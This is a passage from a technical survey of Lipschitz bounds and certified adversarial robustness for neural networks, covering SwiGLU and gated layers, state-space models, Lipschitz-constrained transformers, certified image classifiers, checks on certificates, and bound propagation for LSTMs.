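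Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, observed such growth in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with 8-bit numbers, which are fast but have a narrow range. Training went normally for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged. The rows of W_g and W_v for a hidden unit that produced extreme values had grown longer and, between 125 and 210 billion tokens, had begun to point in nearly the same direction.

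For two rows at an angle θ of at most 90°, the product of the two linear maps is at most r_g · r_v · R² · (1 + cos θ)/2, so changing only the rows' direction from perpendicular to parallel doubles the worst case. The effect is larger on ordinary tokens, because both factors peak on the same tokens when the rows are parallel.

Fishman and colleagues attribute the alignment to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the gate has levelled off on every training example, the two rows satisfy w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁ at the end of training, for some symmetric matrix A. They conclude that the rows must be equal or opposite, but this does not quite follow. If A swaps two coordinates, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) also satisfy both equations. The alignment they measured is still real, but weight decay does not force it in every case.

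They traced the divergence to SwiGLU by keeping only its output in 16 bits, after which training converged. But a large Lipschitz constant was not enough to cause the failure, because the same model trained stably in 16 bits. Their remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, is further evidence of this. It rescales each hidden unit before rounding and reverses the scaling after the next linear map, so apart from rounding, it doesn't change the layer's function or Lipschitz constant. With Smooth-SwiGLU, 8-bit training continued to 2 trillion tokens and matched the accuracy of the 16-bit model. The unbounded product can produce such large activations, but training diverged because of the narrow range of the 8-bit numbers.

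SwiGLU is probably not the only weak point. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that a wide range of existing architectures diverged early in training when attention also ran in 8 bits.

Some developers of open-weight models now clamp the factors directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions a clamp in its SwiGLU layers, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the numbers: the linear factor stays between −10 and 10, and the gate has an upper limit of 10. Both factors are then bounded and Lipschitz, so the layer has a Lipschitz bound for all inputs, even without normalization:

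‖W_o‖ · (11‖W_g‖ + 10‖W_v‖).

With matrix norms of 1, this bound is 21. Adding a normalization layer with gain 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵ in front raises it to about 6,600, about a third of the unclamped bound in the example above. Neither company presents the clamp as a robustness measure. DeepSeek reports that it removes outliers and steadies training without reducing performance, but that the underlying mechanisms are not fully understood. The Lipschitz argument explains why no activation can exceed 100, but not why the training loss becomes steadier.

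*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the median expert stayed stable and the training loss looked normal. Clipping the hidden activations stopped the growth, whereas scaling down weight matrices with large outputs only delayed it, presumably because the weights could grow again.

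The Step report names normalization before the layer as one of the causes, whereas Pethick calls it essential for SwiGLU. Both can be right, because normalization bounds the layer's input, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite for any fixed weights, but does not limit how large the weights grow during training.

Clamping did not help everywhere. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, found that it delayed sudden jumps in the loss during 8-bit training of a large model but did not prevent them. Their replacement keeps the linear factor x₁ and changes the gate to

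x₂^(m/(√x₂ + 1)) · σ(x₂) for positive x₂.

With m = 3, as in their experiments, this gate rises to about 5.3 and then slowly falls back to 1, so the output grows about linearly instead of quadratically. They report more stable training and competitive accuracy. But PowLU is not Lipschitz on all inputs, because its slope with respect to x₂ is about 1.3 · x₁ at x₂ = 1, and x₁ has no bound.

### Gates on attention outputs

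Some recent models also multiply the output of each attention head by a sigmoid gate that reads the same normalized token. Here the gate is bounded by construction, and the attention output is bounded because it is a weighted average of values computed from normalized tokens. Let L be the Lipschitz bound of the attention heads, M the greatest length of their combined output for one token, and r_a the row norm of the gate matrix W_a. For a gate between 0 and 1, Pethick's bound is

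‖W_O‖ · (L + M · r_a/4),

where W_O is the output matrix and 1/4 is the sigmoid's constant. The gate usually adds little. The example head from the earlier sections had a worst-token bound of 155 and tokens no longer than 27.7. Adding a gate with row norm 1 raises the bound to about 162.

Moving a token by a distance δ changes each gate by at most r_a·δ/4, however many gates there are, so the bound uses the row norm r_a rather than the spectral norm of W_a. If 4,096 gates all have the same weight row of length 1, the row norm of W_a is 1 but its spectral norm is 64, and using the spectral norm would overestimate the gate's contribution by a factor of 64.

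*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested such gates in models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. It attributes their benefit to the added nonlinearity and to sparsity, since many gate values are close to zero. The gated models also had no attention sinks, which could make them less sensitive on ordinary text. But a certificate must cover the largest value each gate can take and the worst attention pattern, so neither the sparsity nor the lack of sinks lowers the bound by itself.

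Gate weights can also grow during training. Pethick reports that the developers of Marin, an open language-model project, saw the norms of their attention gates increase in a large run in 2026 and added weight decay to the gates. He suggests a row-norm update instead. In his small Shakespeare model, this update lowered the loss by 0.024, compared with 0.015 for Aurora, when the gate matrix had four times as many rows as columns. It made no difference when the matrix was square. He did not test the update on Marin, and the growth of Marin's gates is not evidence that the model became more sensitive to its inputs.

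### State-space models

A gated state-space model replaces attention by a recurrence. It carries a state h from token to token and multiplies it by a gate at every step:

```
a_k = σ(W_a z_k + b)                 gate
h_k = a_k ∘ h_{k−1} + W_V z_k        PRODUCT: a ∘ h
y_k = W_O h_k                        output
```

The product a∘h resembles the forget gate times the cell state in an LSTM, but here the gate depends only on the current normalized token z_k, not on the old state. Two copies that read the same tokens therefore always converge if the largest gate value ρ is below 1, whatever the other weights are.

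The normalization layer bounds the gate's argument and the new content W_V z_k, but the bound on the old state has to come from the recurrence. If tokens have length at most R and the state starts at zero, the same geometric series as for the LSTM gives

‖h_k‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖R/(1 − ρ).

When two input sequences differ by δ_k at step k, the gap between their states grows by at most ‖W_V‖δ_k through the new content and by ‖h_{k−1}‖ · r_a · δ_k/4 through the gate. The old gap shrinks by a factor of at least ρ. Adding up these effects over the whole sequence gives Pethick's bound in the Euclidean norm:

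‖W_O‖‖W_V‖/(1 − ρ) · (1 + R · r_a/(4(1 − ρ))).

The factor 1/(1 − ρ) appears twice, because a longer memory allows a larger state for the gate to multiply and also makes each change last longer. The table sets all matrix and row norms to 1 and assumes a normalization layer with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Other normalization layers multiply the bound by their own constant.

| Largest gate value ρ | Bound for R = 1 | Bound for R = 64 |
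|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 1,610 |
| 0.99 | 2,600 | 160,100 |

For gates close to 1, making the memory ten times as long makes the bound almost a hundred times as large. However, the row norm affects ρ. With R = 64 and no bias, keeping ρ at 0.9 requires a row norm of at most 0.034, and the bound is then about 65.

The true sensitivity grows more slowly than this. A state can reach its largest size only if its gate has stayed near ρ, where the sigmoid is almost flat. At a constant gate value of 0.99, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.01 instead of its maximum of 1/4, so the slope times the state's size of 100 is about 1. For a single state entry with all constants equal to 1, accounting for this limits the effect of a lasting input change to 3/(1 − ρ) times the change, or 300 for ρ = 0.99. The effect of a one-step change, summed over all later steps, can still be as large as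 the quadratic bound allows if the gate is half open at just that step. Interpolating between these two cases gives a Euclidean bound of about 880 instead of 2,600, which grows as (1 − ρ)^(−3/2) instead of (1 − ρ)^(−2).

Mamba, a widely used state-space model, also lets each token determine what is written to the state and how the state is read. Pethick's proof still works if both operations are bounded and Lipschitz on normalized tokens. The maximum size of a write then replaces ‖W_V‖R in the state bound, and the readout adds one more product. Mamba's gate has the form exp(−a · softplus(u)), where softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) and a is a positive decay rate. For a = 1 this is σ(−u), which has a maximum slope of 1/4. The maximum slope increases with a but never exceeds 1/e, about 0.37.

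Gated linear attention stores a matrix instead of a vector. At each step a gate scales the rows of this matrix, and the model adds the product of a key and a value. It then multiplies the stored matrix by a query to produce the output. If the key, value, query and output matrices all have norm 1, the argument above gives the bound

R²/(1 − ρ) · (3 + R · r_a/(4(1 − ρ))).

With R and r_a equal to 1, the bound is 7, 55 and 2,800 for the three gate values in the table. It grows much faster with token size than before, because the output multiplies a key, a value and a query that all grow with the token. For R = 64 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is about 6.7 million, so a small R matters even more here than in the simpler recurrence.

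## Turning a Lipschitz bound into a robustness certificate

A robustness certificate needs one Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, computed from the constants of its blocks, and a formula that converts L into a distance each input can move without changing the network's prediction.

### The certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin is the winning score's lead over the runner-up. Suppose the map from input to scores has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L and the input moves by a distance ε, so that the vector of scores moves by at most Lε. The margin shrinks fastest if the winning score falls by some amount t while the runner-up rises by t. This movement has length √2·t and reduces the margin by 2t, so the margin falls by at most √2 times the distance the scores move. The prediction therefore cannot change if ε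 is below

margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* gives the version for other p-norms, which replaces √2 with 2^(1−1/p). This factor is 2 for the ∞-norm and 1 for the 1-norm.

For example, if the scores are 4.1, 2.7 and 0.5 and L = 5, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4/(5√2), or about 0.198. This exceeds the radius most commonly tested in image classification, which is 36/255 (about 0.141) with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of size 36/255 is small. It can change one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each.

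Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so neither is informative alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

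A linear last layer, with one weight row per class, often allows a larger radius. The difference between two scores then depends on the difference between their rows. If L₀ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, the factor √2·L becomes L₀ times the length of that difference, which is never larger. The certificate must take the smallest radius over all competing classes, because the runner-up may no longer be the class with the smallest radius.

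A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. To raise it, they train for large margins as well as a small L. The GloRo method, for example, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·Lε. An input is certified at radius ε when this extra class does not have the highest score.

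### Composing residual blocks

Transformers add each block's output to its input. If a block has Lipschitz constant L, the sum x + block(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) applies this rule to language-model embeddings. A 12-layer transformer has 24 of these additions, two per layer, because each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Even if every block has constant 1, the bound for the whole network is 2²⁴, about 17 million, and a margin of 1.4 gives a radius of 0.00000006.

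This growth can occur in practice, since each addition doubles all distances if every block returns its input unchanged. A block that returns −x also has Lipschitz constant 1, but adding its output to x always gives zero. The bound 1 + L depends only on the constant, so it has to cover the worse case.

Replacing the sum by a weighted average avoids the doubling. With N blocks, each step computes

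(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

whose constant is at most 1 + (L − 1)/N. If L = 1, this equals 1 at any depth. By comparison, the scaled blocks of Qi and colleagues, which keep the full x, have a bound of e ≈ 2.7 for L = 1.

Averaging helps much less when the blocks have a large Lipschitz constant L. With 24 blocks, the bound is 2.7 for L = 2 and about 2,100 for L = 10. For L = 155, the worst-token bound of the example attention head from earlier sections, averaging gives about 8 · 10²⁰ and plain addition about 4 · 10⁵².

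The Lipschitz constant of an attention block also depends on the size of its inputs, which earlier blocks determine. Without normalization layers, the calculation therefore needs two passes. The first bounds the token size at every depth, and the second uses these bounds to compute and combine the constants. The same difficulty arises in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), where an attention layer is 1-Lipschitz only for certain step sizes. These step sizes depend on the input domain, so each layer's definition must specify its input and output domains.

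### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used weighted averages and the two-pass calculation to train language models with up to 145 million parameters. They removed all normalization layers and limited the weights instead. They measured each token by its root mean square (RMS), took the largest value over all tokens, and rescaled the matrix norms to match.

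Their attention layer comes from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* and divides the dot product of query and key by d instead of √d. Two vectors with d entries and RMS 1 have a dot product of at most d in absolute value, so every score lies between −1 and 1. A change in a query changes each score by at most the RMS of that change. If each score changes by at most η, the query's attention weights change by at most η in total, so the weighted average of values with RMS 1 also changes by at most η. The same bound holds for changes in the keys, and averaging never enlarges a change in the values. Attention is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the sense that its output changes by at most the sum of the changes in queries, keys and values.

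If the queries, keys and values have RMS sizes of at most q, k and v, the constant becomes max(1, v · max(q, k)). All three come from the same token, so their changes can add up to three times the token's change even when the weight matrices have norm 1. Newhouse and colleagues therefore also divide the attention output by 3. If the scores are multiplied by a different number s, the same argument gives max(1, s·d·v·max(q, k)). This is safer than their published formula, which has √(s·d) in front and is valid only if the calculation also rescales the query and key weights.

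Limiting the scores makes attention much less selective. With scores between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another, so no token out of 1,000 can receive more than about 0.7% of a query's attention.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the weights during training. Three of them did best in their tests on small image classifiers:

- Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix when its norm exceeds the cap.
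- Spectral hard capping approximately cuts every singular value above the cap down to it.
- Spectral soft capping replaces each singular value x by x − αx³, then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 hardly changes.

With Muon as the optimizer, the soft cap provably bounds the weight norm, because each Muon update has a known maximum norm and α can be set just large enough to undo the growth that one update can cause. Ordinary weight decay with rate λ also guarantees under Muon that the weight norm cannot grow past 1/λ. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such guarantee and generally needed a larger Lipschitz bound for the same performance. In one pair of image classifiers with about 45% accuracy, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon classifier's accuracy also fell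 more slowly under attack.

On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of characters correctly. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, but it used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

The results on internet text were much worse. The table shows how often the 145-million-parameter models predicted the next token correctly.

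| Model | Cap on weight norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
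| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline therefore required four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a margin of 10, that bound gives a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶³. Adding a number that small to 1 in double-precision arithmetic just returns 1, so the certificate is useless in practice.

Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. This is plausible, but small activations on one batch of text do not limit the slope on other inputs. They do support a different benefit, stable training. The constrained models trained stably without normalization layers, while the same architecture without weight limits diverged.

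One step in the published calculation makes the bounds slightly too small. The feed-forward layers use GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289, which gives the activation a Lipschitz constant of 1. The formula then divides the layer's constant by 1.1289 again, which is correct for the size of the activations but not for their slope. Fixing this multiplies the bound for 12 feed-forward layers by at most 4.3, which hardly matters when the bound is 10²⁶⁴. For weights of norm 1, the bound increases by about 6%, which could matter to a claim that the constant is below 10.

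### Certified image classifiers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) converts pre-trained vision transformers to L2 attention, a Lipschitz form of attention designed by Kim and colleagues. The method alternates between shrinking the weights and pulling each layer's outputs back towards those of the original model, then fine-tunes the result.

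*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) removes attention. Its network mixes neighbouring patches by shifting some channels sideways or up and down, which is a fixed linear operation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also uses shifts, because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", and scales the approach up to 2 billion parameters. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses. The first three rows are from the *LipShiFT* paper.

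| Model | How it mixes patches | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 33.1% (75.1%) | 9.1% (46.2%) | 2.3% (36.3%) |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 65.2% (73.6%) | 35.8% (44.5%) | 28.1% (36.2%) |
| LiResNet | Convolutions | 78.1% (87.0%) | 50.1% (62.1%) | 37.0% (48.4%) |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 81.7% (92.7%) | 55.2% (63.6%) | 35.0% (45.5%) |

The models differ in size and training data, which for some includes additional generated images. But CertViT and LipShiFT have similar ordinary accuracy, so the large gap in their certified accuracy comes mostly from differences in the size of their margins relative to their Lipschitz bounds. The bound for L2 attention grows with the number of patches, and calculating CertViT's overall bound requires multiplying it through 6 to 12 layers.

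LipNeXt's bound is much tighter because its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve the length of every vector. Multiplying the norms of other matrices can overestimate how much they stretch a vector together, because the directions each one stretches most may not line up. Orthogonal matrices avoid this overestimate because they stretch no direction more than another. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 68.6% at radius 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On the full ImageNet dataset, it reaches 41.2% at 36/255, and a separately trained model reaches 22.4% at radius 1.

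In LipShiFT, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate at test time to account for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This is valid only if the deployed network scales its activations down by that factor. Common software instead scales them up during training and leaves them unchanged at test time, in which case the certified radii are too large.

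According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, published in October 2026, no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The best certified image classifiers avoid the problem by not multiplying two functions of the input.

### What a radius in embedding space covers

A language model converts each input token into a vector, its embedding. A Lipschitz certificate that starts from the embeddings covers every small change to these vectors, such as rounding errors or added noise. It covers a replaced word only if the new word's embedding lies within the certified radius of the old one.

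This condition is hard to meet. Suppose all embeddings have 768 entries and RMS 1, so their length is 27.7. Two words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 are then 12.4 apart. A certified radius of 0.2 is too small to cover replacing one with the other, even if they mean the same thing. A radius of 13 would cover every replacement with a similarity of at least 0.9, but these may include opposites, such as "bad" for "good", which should change the prediction.

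For a fixed list of allowed synonyms, a certificate can use r, the largest distance between any word and its substitutes. Replacing m words then moves the input by at most r in the worst-token norm and √m·r in the Euclidean norm. Inserting or deleting a word is harder to cover because it shifts every later word.

A certificate for one predicted token extends to a longer answer if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The smallest radius over all steps certifies the whole answer. An input perturbation smaller than this radius changes no generated token, so each step starts from the same earlier output.

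*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer with respect to an edit distance instead of a distance between embeddings. One pass through the network then certifies robustness up to some number of insertions, deletions and replacements, which is much easier to interpret for text than an embedding distance.

### Checking a certificate

A reviewer should first establish where each constant is valid. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) compute guaranteed bounds on the Lipschitz constant over a small ball around an input. If such a bound L holds on a ball of radius ρ, the certified radius is the smaller of ρ and margin/(√2·L). In the earlier example, if L = 5 is valid only within a distance of 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1, even though the formula margin/(√2·L)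 gives 0.198.

The same check applies inside the network, where each block's inputs must provably stay in the set for which its Lipschitz constant holds. Measurements on sample inputs do not prove this. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces transformer blocks with simpler approximations and bounds the resulting error. It measures each block's error on test prompts and explicitly assumes the global Lipschitz property, so its result is conditional on that assumption. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* treats it as known that feed-forward blocks are Lipschitz, which is false for SwiGLU unless its input is bounded.

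Every block also has to use the same norm, or the calculation has to include a conversion factor. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) includes the factor √d for attacks that can change all d entries of the input by up to ε, because such a change can have Euclidean length √d·ε. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.2 covers a change of only 0.13 brightness levels in every entry. Newhouse and colleagues list a bound of 10¹³⁰ for Qi and colleagues' design, but this bound is not comparable with their own, because it uses the Euclidean norm and theirs measure only the token that changes most. They also insert the head dimension, 128, where the theorem has the number of tokens.

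Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Newhouse and colleagues used two iterations and found that weight norms exceeded their caps by around 10%. If a calculation multiplies 48 norms and each is 10% larger than its estimate, the true product is about 100 times the estimated one.

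A certificate needs an upper bound on the spectral norm, such as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). For a 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix, the Frobenius norm is 27.7, while the spectral norm is 1. Gram iteration tightens the bound by repeatedly replacing the matrix G with GᵀG. After k rounds, the Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix, raised to the power 1/2^k, is still an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm. For the orthogonal matrix, this bound is 1.11 after five rounds and 1.003 after ten.

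Normalization layers are worth checking in the code as well as the paper. A certificate that treats LayerNorm as 1-Lipschitz leaves out the factor gain/√ε. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official code for Qi and colleagues' attention sets ε to 0, although the theorem needs a positive ε. The published bound therefore doesn't apply to the model that the code trains.

Finally, the reviewer should attack the model within the certified radius. A single successful attack disproves the certificate if it stays within the stated norm and set. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports such a case for GloRo's reference software. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than were left uncertified. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

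Failed attacks don't prove a certificate correct, so it helps to test the certifying software on networks already known to be robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs attention classifiers for this purpose. Its proof shows that each query keeps the same highest-scoring token and uses the softmax constant of 1/2 to bound the change in the attention output. It then requires a margin large enough that this change can't alter the prediction. A verifier that reports a successful attack on such a network is therefore wrong.

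### Reporting the gap between the bounds

A search for large Jacobians gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it covers only some of the inputs. Luo and colleagues use gradient ascent this way to check the constants of activation functions. The search is more reliable for these functions than for a deep network, because the slope of a function of one variable can be plotted.

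The search must use the whole network. The product of the largest Jacobian norms found in separate layers is not an upper bound, and it is not a lower bound either, because the worst inputs for different layers may never occur together.

A useful report gives lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for the same norm and input set, and describes how thorough the search for the lower bound was. For the example with a margin of 1.4, the report might give a lower bound of 3.1, found with 1,000 searches, and an upper bound of 5 for the Euclidean constant on a ball of radius 0.5. The certified radius from the margin formula is then 0.198, and a tighter upper bound on that ball could raise it to at most 0.32.

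The report should also include the smallest successful attack. If an attack changes the prediction at a distance of 0.45, the true distance to the nearest change of prediction lies between 0.198 and 0.45. This range is more informative than the ratio of the two Lipschitz bounds, because part of the gap can come from the margin formula. The formula assumes the network is at its steepest all the way from the input to the decision boundary, so even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a radius that is much too small.

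## Certifying robustness by enclosing the products directly

If a trained network's Lipschitz bound gives too small a radius, one can instead choose a perturbation size ε and compute a range that provably contains every output the network can produce within ε of a given input. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout that range, no perturbation of size up to ε can change the prediction. Repeating the calculation with larger and smaller ε finds the largest radius the method can certify. The result holds only for that input, so each new input needs its own calculation.

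These methods replace each nonlinear operation with a relaxation, a simpler set or pair of bounding functions that provably encloses it. The relaxation only has to hold for the values that can occur near the given input. For example, if a gate's argument stays near 5, the calculation uses the sigmoid's small slope there instead of its maximum slope of 1/4.

### Intervals and McCormick planes

The simplest enclosure is an interval. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the product xy lies between the smallest and largest of the four corner products ac, ad, bc and bd, because xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. For a gate x in [0.4, 0.6] and a signal y in [−1, 1], the corner products are −0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.6, so xy lies in [−0.6, 0.6].

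This interval is exact, but it doesn't record that xy rises and falls with y. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5y. The true result, (x − 0.5)y, stays between −0.1 and 0.1, but interval arithmetic combines the worst cases of xy and 0.5y and gives [−1.1, 1.1]. Over many layers, this widening usually makes the output range useless, unless training has kept the intervals small. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained text classifiers this way in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). They used intervals to bound the worst loss that any combination of allowed word substitutions could cause, and minimised that bound during training.

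McCormick's planes keep the link to x and y. Each comes from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative on the rectangle:

```
xy ≥ c·x + a·y − a·c        from (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0
xy ≥ d·x + b·y − b·d        from (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0
xy ≤ d·x + a·y − a·d        from (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0
xy ≤ c·x + b·y − b·c        from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0
```

The gap between xy and the nearer of the two lower planes is greatest at the centre of the rectangle, where it equals a quarter of the product of the two widths. The same holds for the upper planes. In the example, the widths are 0.2 and 2, so the greatest gap is 0.2 · 2/4 = 0.1. The average of the two lower planes is 0.5y − 0.1, and that of the two upper planes is 0.5y + 0.1. Subtracting 0.5y from both leaves [−0.1, 0.1], which is the exact answer and one-eleventh as wide as the interval result.

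No other plane below xy is closer to it at the centre. Any such plane must lie at or below xy at the corners (a, d) and (b, c), and its value at the centre is the average of its values at those two corners. At the centre, it is therefore below xy by at least a quarter of the product of the interval widths.

If both widths come from a perturbation, halving the perturbation cuts the gap to a quarter. This is the main advantage of planes over intervals, whose error typically only halves.

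Both factors still need finite bounds. If x lies in [0.4, 0.6] but y can be any number, no plane lies above xy everywhere, because its slope in y would have to be at least 0.6 to stay above xy for large positive y and at most 0.4 for large negative y. In attention, the bounds come from normalization or a restricted input set. In an LSTM, they come from following the state step by step from its known starting value, which works on any finite sequence, even if the forget gate can be arbitrarily close to 1.

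### Bounding planes for LSTMs

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, presented the first such certificates for LSTMs and GRUs. An LSTM contains two kinds of product, σ(u)·v for the forget gate times the cell state, and σ(u)·tanh(w) for the other two. Each is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible arguments. Ko and colleagues enclose the whole surface between two planes, which avoids relaxing the sigmoid and the multiplication separately and adding up both errors. The certificate then takes four steps:

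1. Compute the range of every gate argument and cell state, working forward through the sequence.
2. Find a lower and an upper plane for every product on its rectangle.
3. Write the winning class's lead over another class as a linear function of the last hidden state. Replace each product by its lower plane where its coefficient is positive and by its upper plane where it is negative, then repeat for earlier steps until only the inputs remain.
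4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set. If every input entry can change by up to ε, the minimum is the value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

If the minimum is positive for every competing class, the certificate holds. The substitution in step 3 is called linear bound propagation, and step 1 uses it too.

The best planes have no closed-form formula, so Ko and colleagues search for them by gradient descent, which is slow. Certifying 1,000 inputs on 16 graphics processors took about four hours for sequences of four steps and a day for 14 steps.

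Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced this search with a small linear program. They sample 100 points on the rectangle and find the plane that lies below the surface at all of them with the smallest total gap. The plane may cut through the surface between those points, so they compute the largest violation exactly and lower the plane by that amount. For σ(u)·v, the violation can peak only on the edges of the rectangle, because the surface is saddle-shaped inside. For σ(u)·tanh(w), they must also check interior points, which they find by solving a quartic equation.

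The plane with the smallest gap for one product is not always the best for the whole network. Ryou and colleagues therefore also fit planes to points from four triangles of the rectangle, but still require each plane to be valid on the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so they choose the weights by gradient descent to maximise the certified lead. In a small worked example, this raises the lower bound on the lead from −0.11 to 0.01, just enough for a certificate.

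They tested the method on MNIST images of handwritten digits, cut into strips that the LSTM reads in sequence. For a two-layer LSTM with 32 units per layer and four strips, they certified 39% of correctly classified images at ε = 0.013 with single planes and 89% with mixed ones. For perturbations of the first strip, single planes took 65 seconds per image and mixed ones took 348 seconds, compared with 2,160 seconds for the method of Ko and colleagues.

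They also certified speech classifiers, whose preprocessing squares the signal and takes logarithms. With single planes, they certified 70% of spoken-digit recordings against perturbations of up to a ten-thousandth of the loudest sample (−80 decibels). Using intervals for only the squares and logarithms lowered this to 20%.

In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the linear program's objective. The lower and upper planes and the sides of the rectangle form a truncated prism around the surface. The new objective, to be minimised, is a weighted sum of the prism's height at the centre, which determines its volume, and a measure of how far the two planes tilt, used as a proxy for its surface area. The table gives their certified rates with one plane on each side.

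| Task | Perturbation | Ryou and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in 4 strips, 32 units | 0.012 | 45% | 83% |
| Digits in 7 strips, 32 units | 0.012 | 14% | 53% |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 70% | 72% |
| Spoken commands | −100 dB | 44% | 46% |
| Film reviews (word embeddings) | 0.05 | 77% | 84% |
| Film reviews (word embeddings) | 0.07 | 48% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to solving for both planes together. But no constraint involves both planes, and neither does any term of the objective, so the joint problem splits into two independent ones. The improvement more likely comes from the penalty on tilt, since a steeper plane passes more of the uncertainty in its arguments on to the output.

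When both methods mix several planes, Lin and colleagues find little difference between them. Fitting planes to more parts of the rectangle can make a bigger difference. For a two-layer LSTM at ε = 0.020, using 16 small rectangles instead of four triangles raised the share of images certified from 20% to 64% and the time per image from 22 to 38 seconds. For a one-layer LSTM of the same width, the finer division made no difference at that ε.

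### How looseness accumulates over time steps

Each relaxation makes the certified range of the state slightly wider than the true one. The next step starts from this wider range, so its products have larger rectangles and larger gaps. Ko and colleagues found that for LSTMs with 32 units, the certified radius falls as the sequence gets longer, but the size of the smallest successful attack does not.

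| Strips per image | Average certified radius | Average smallest attack found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

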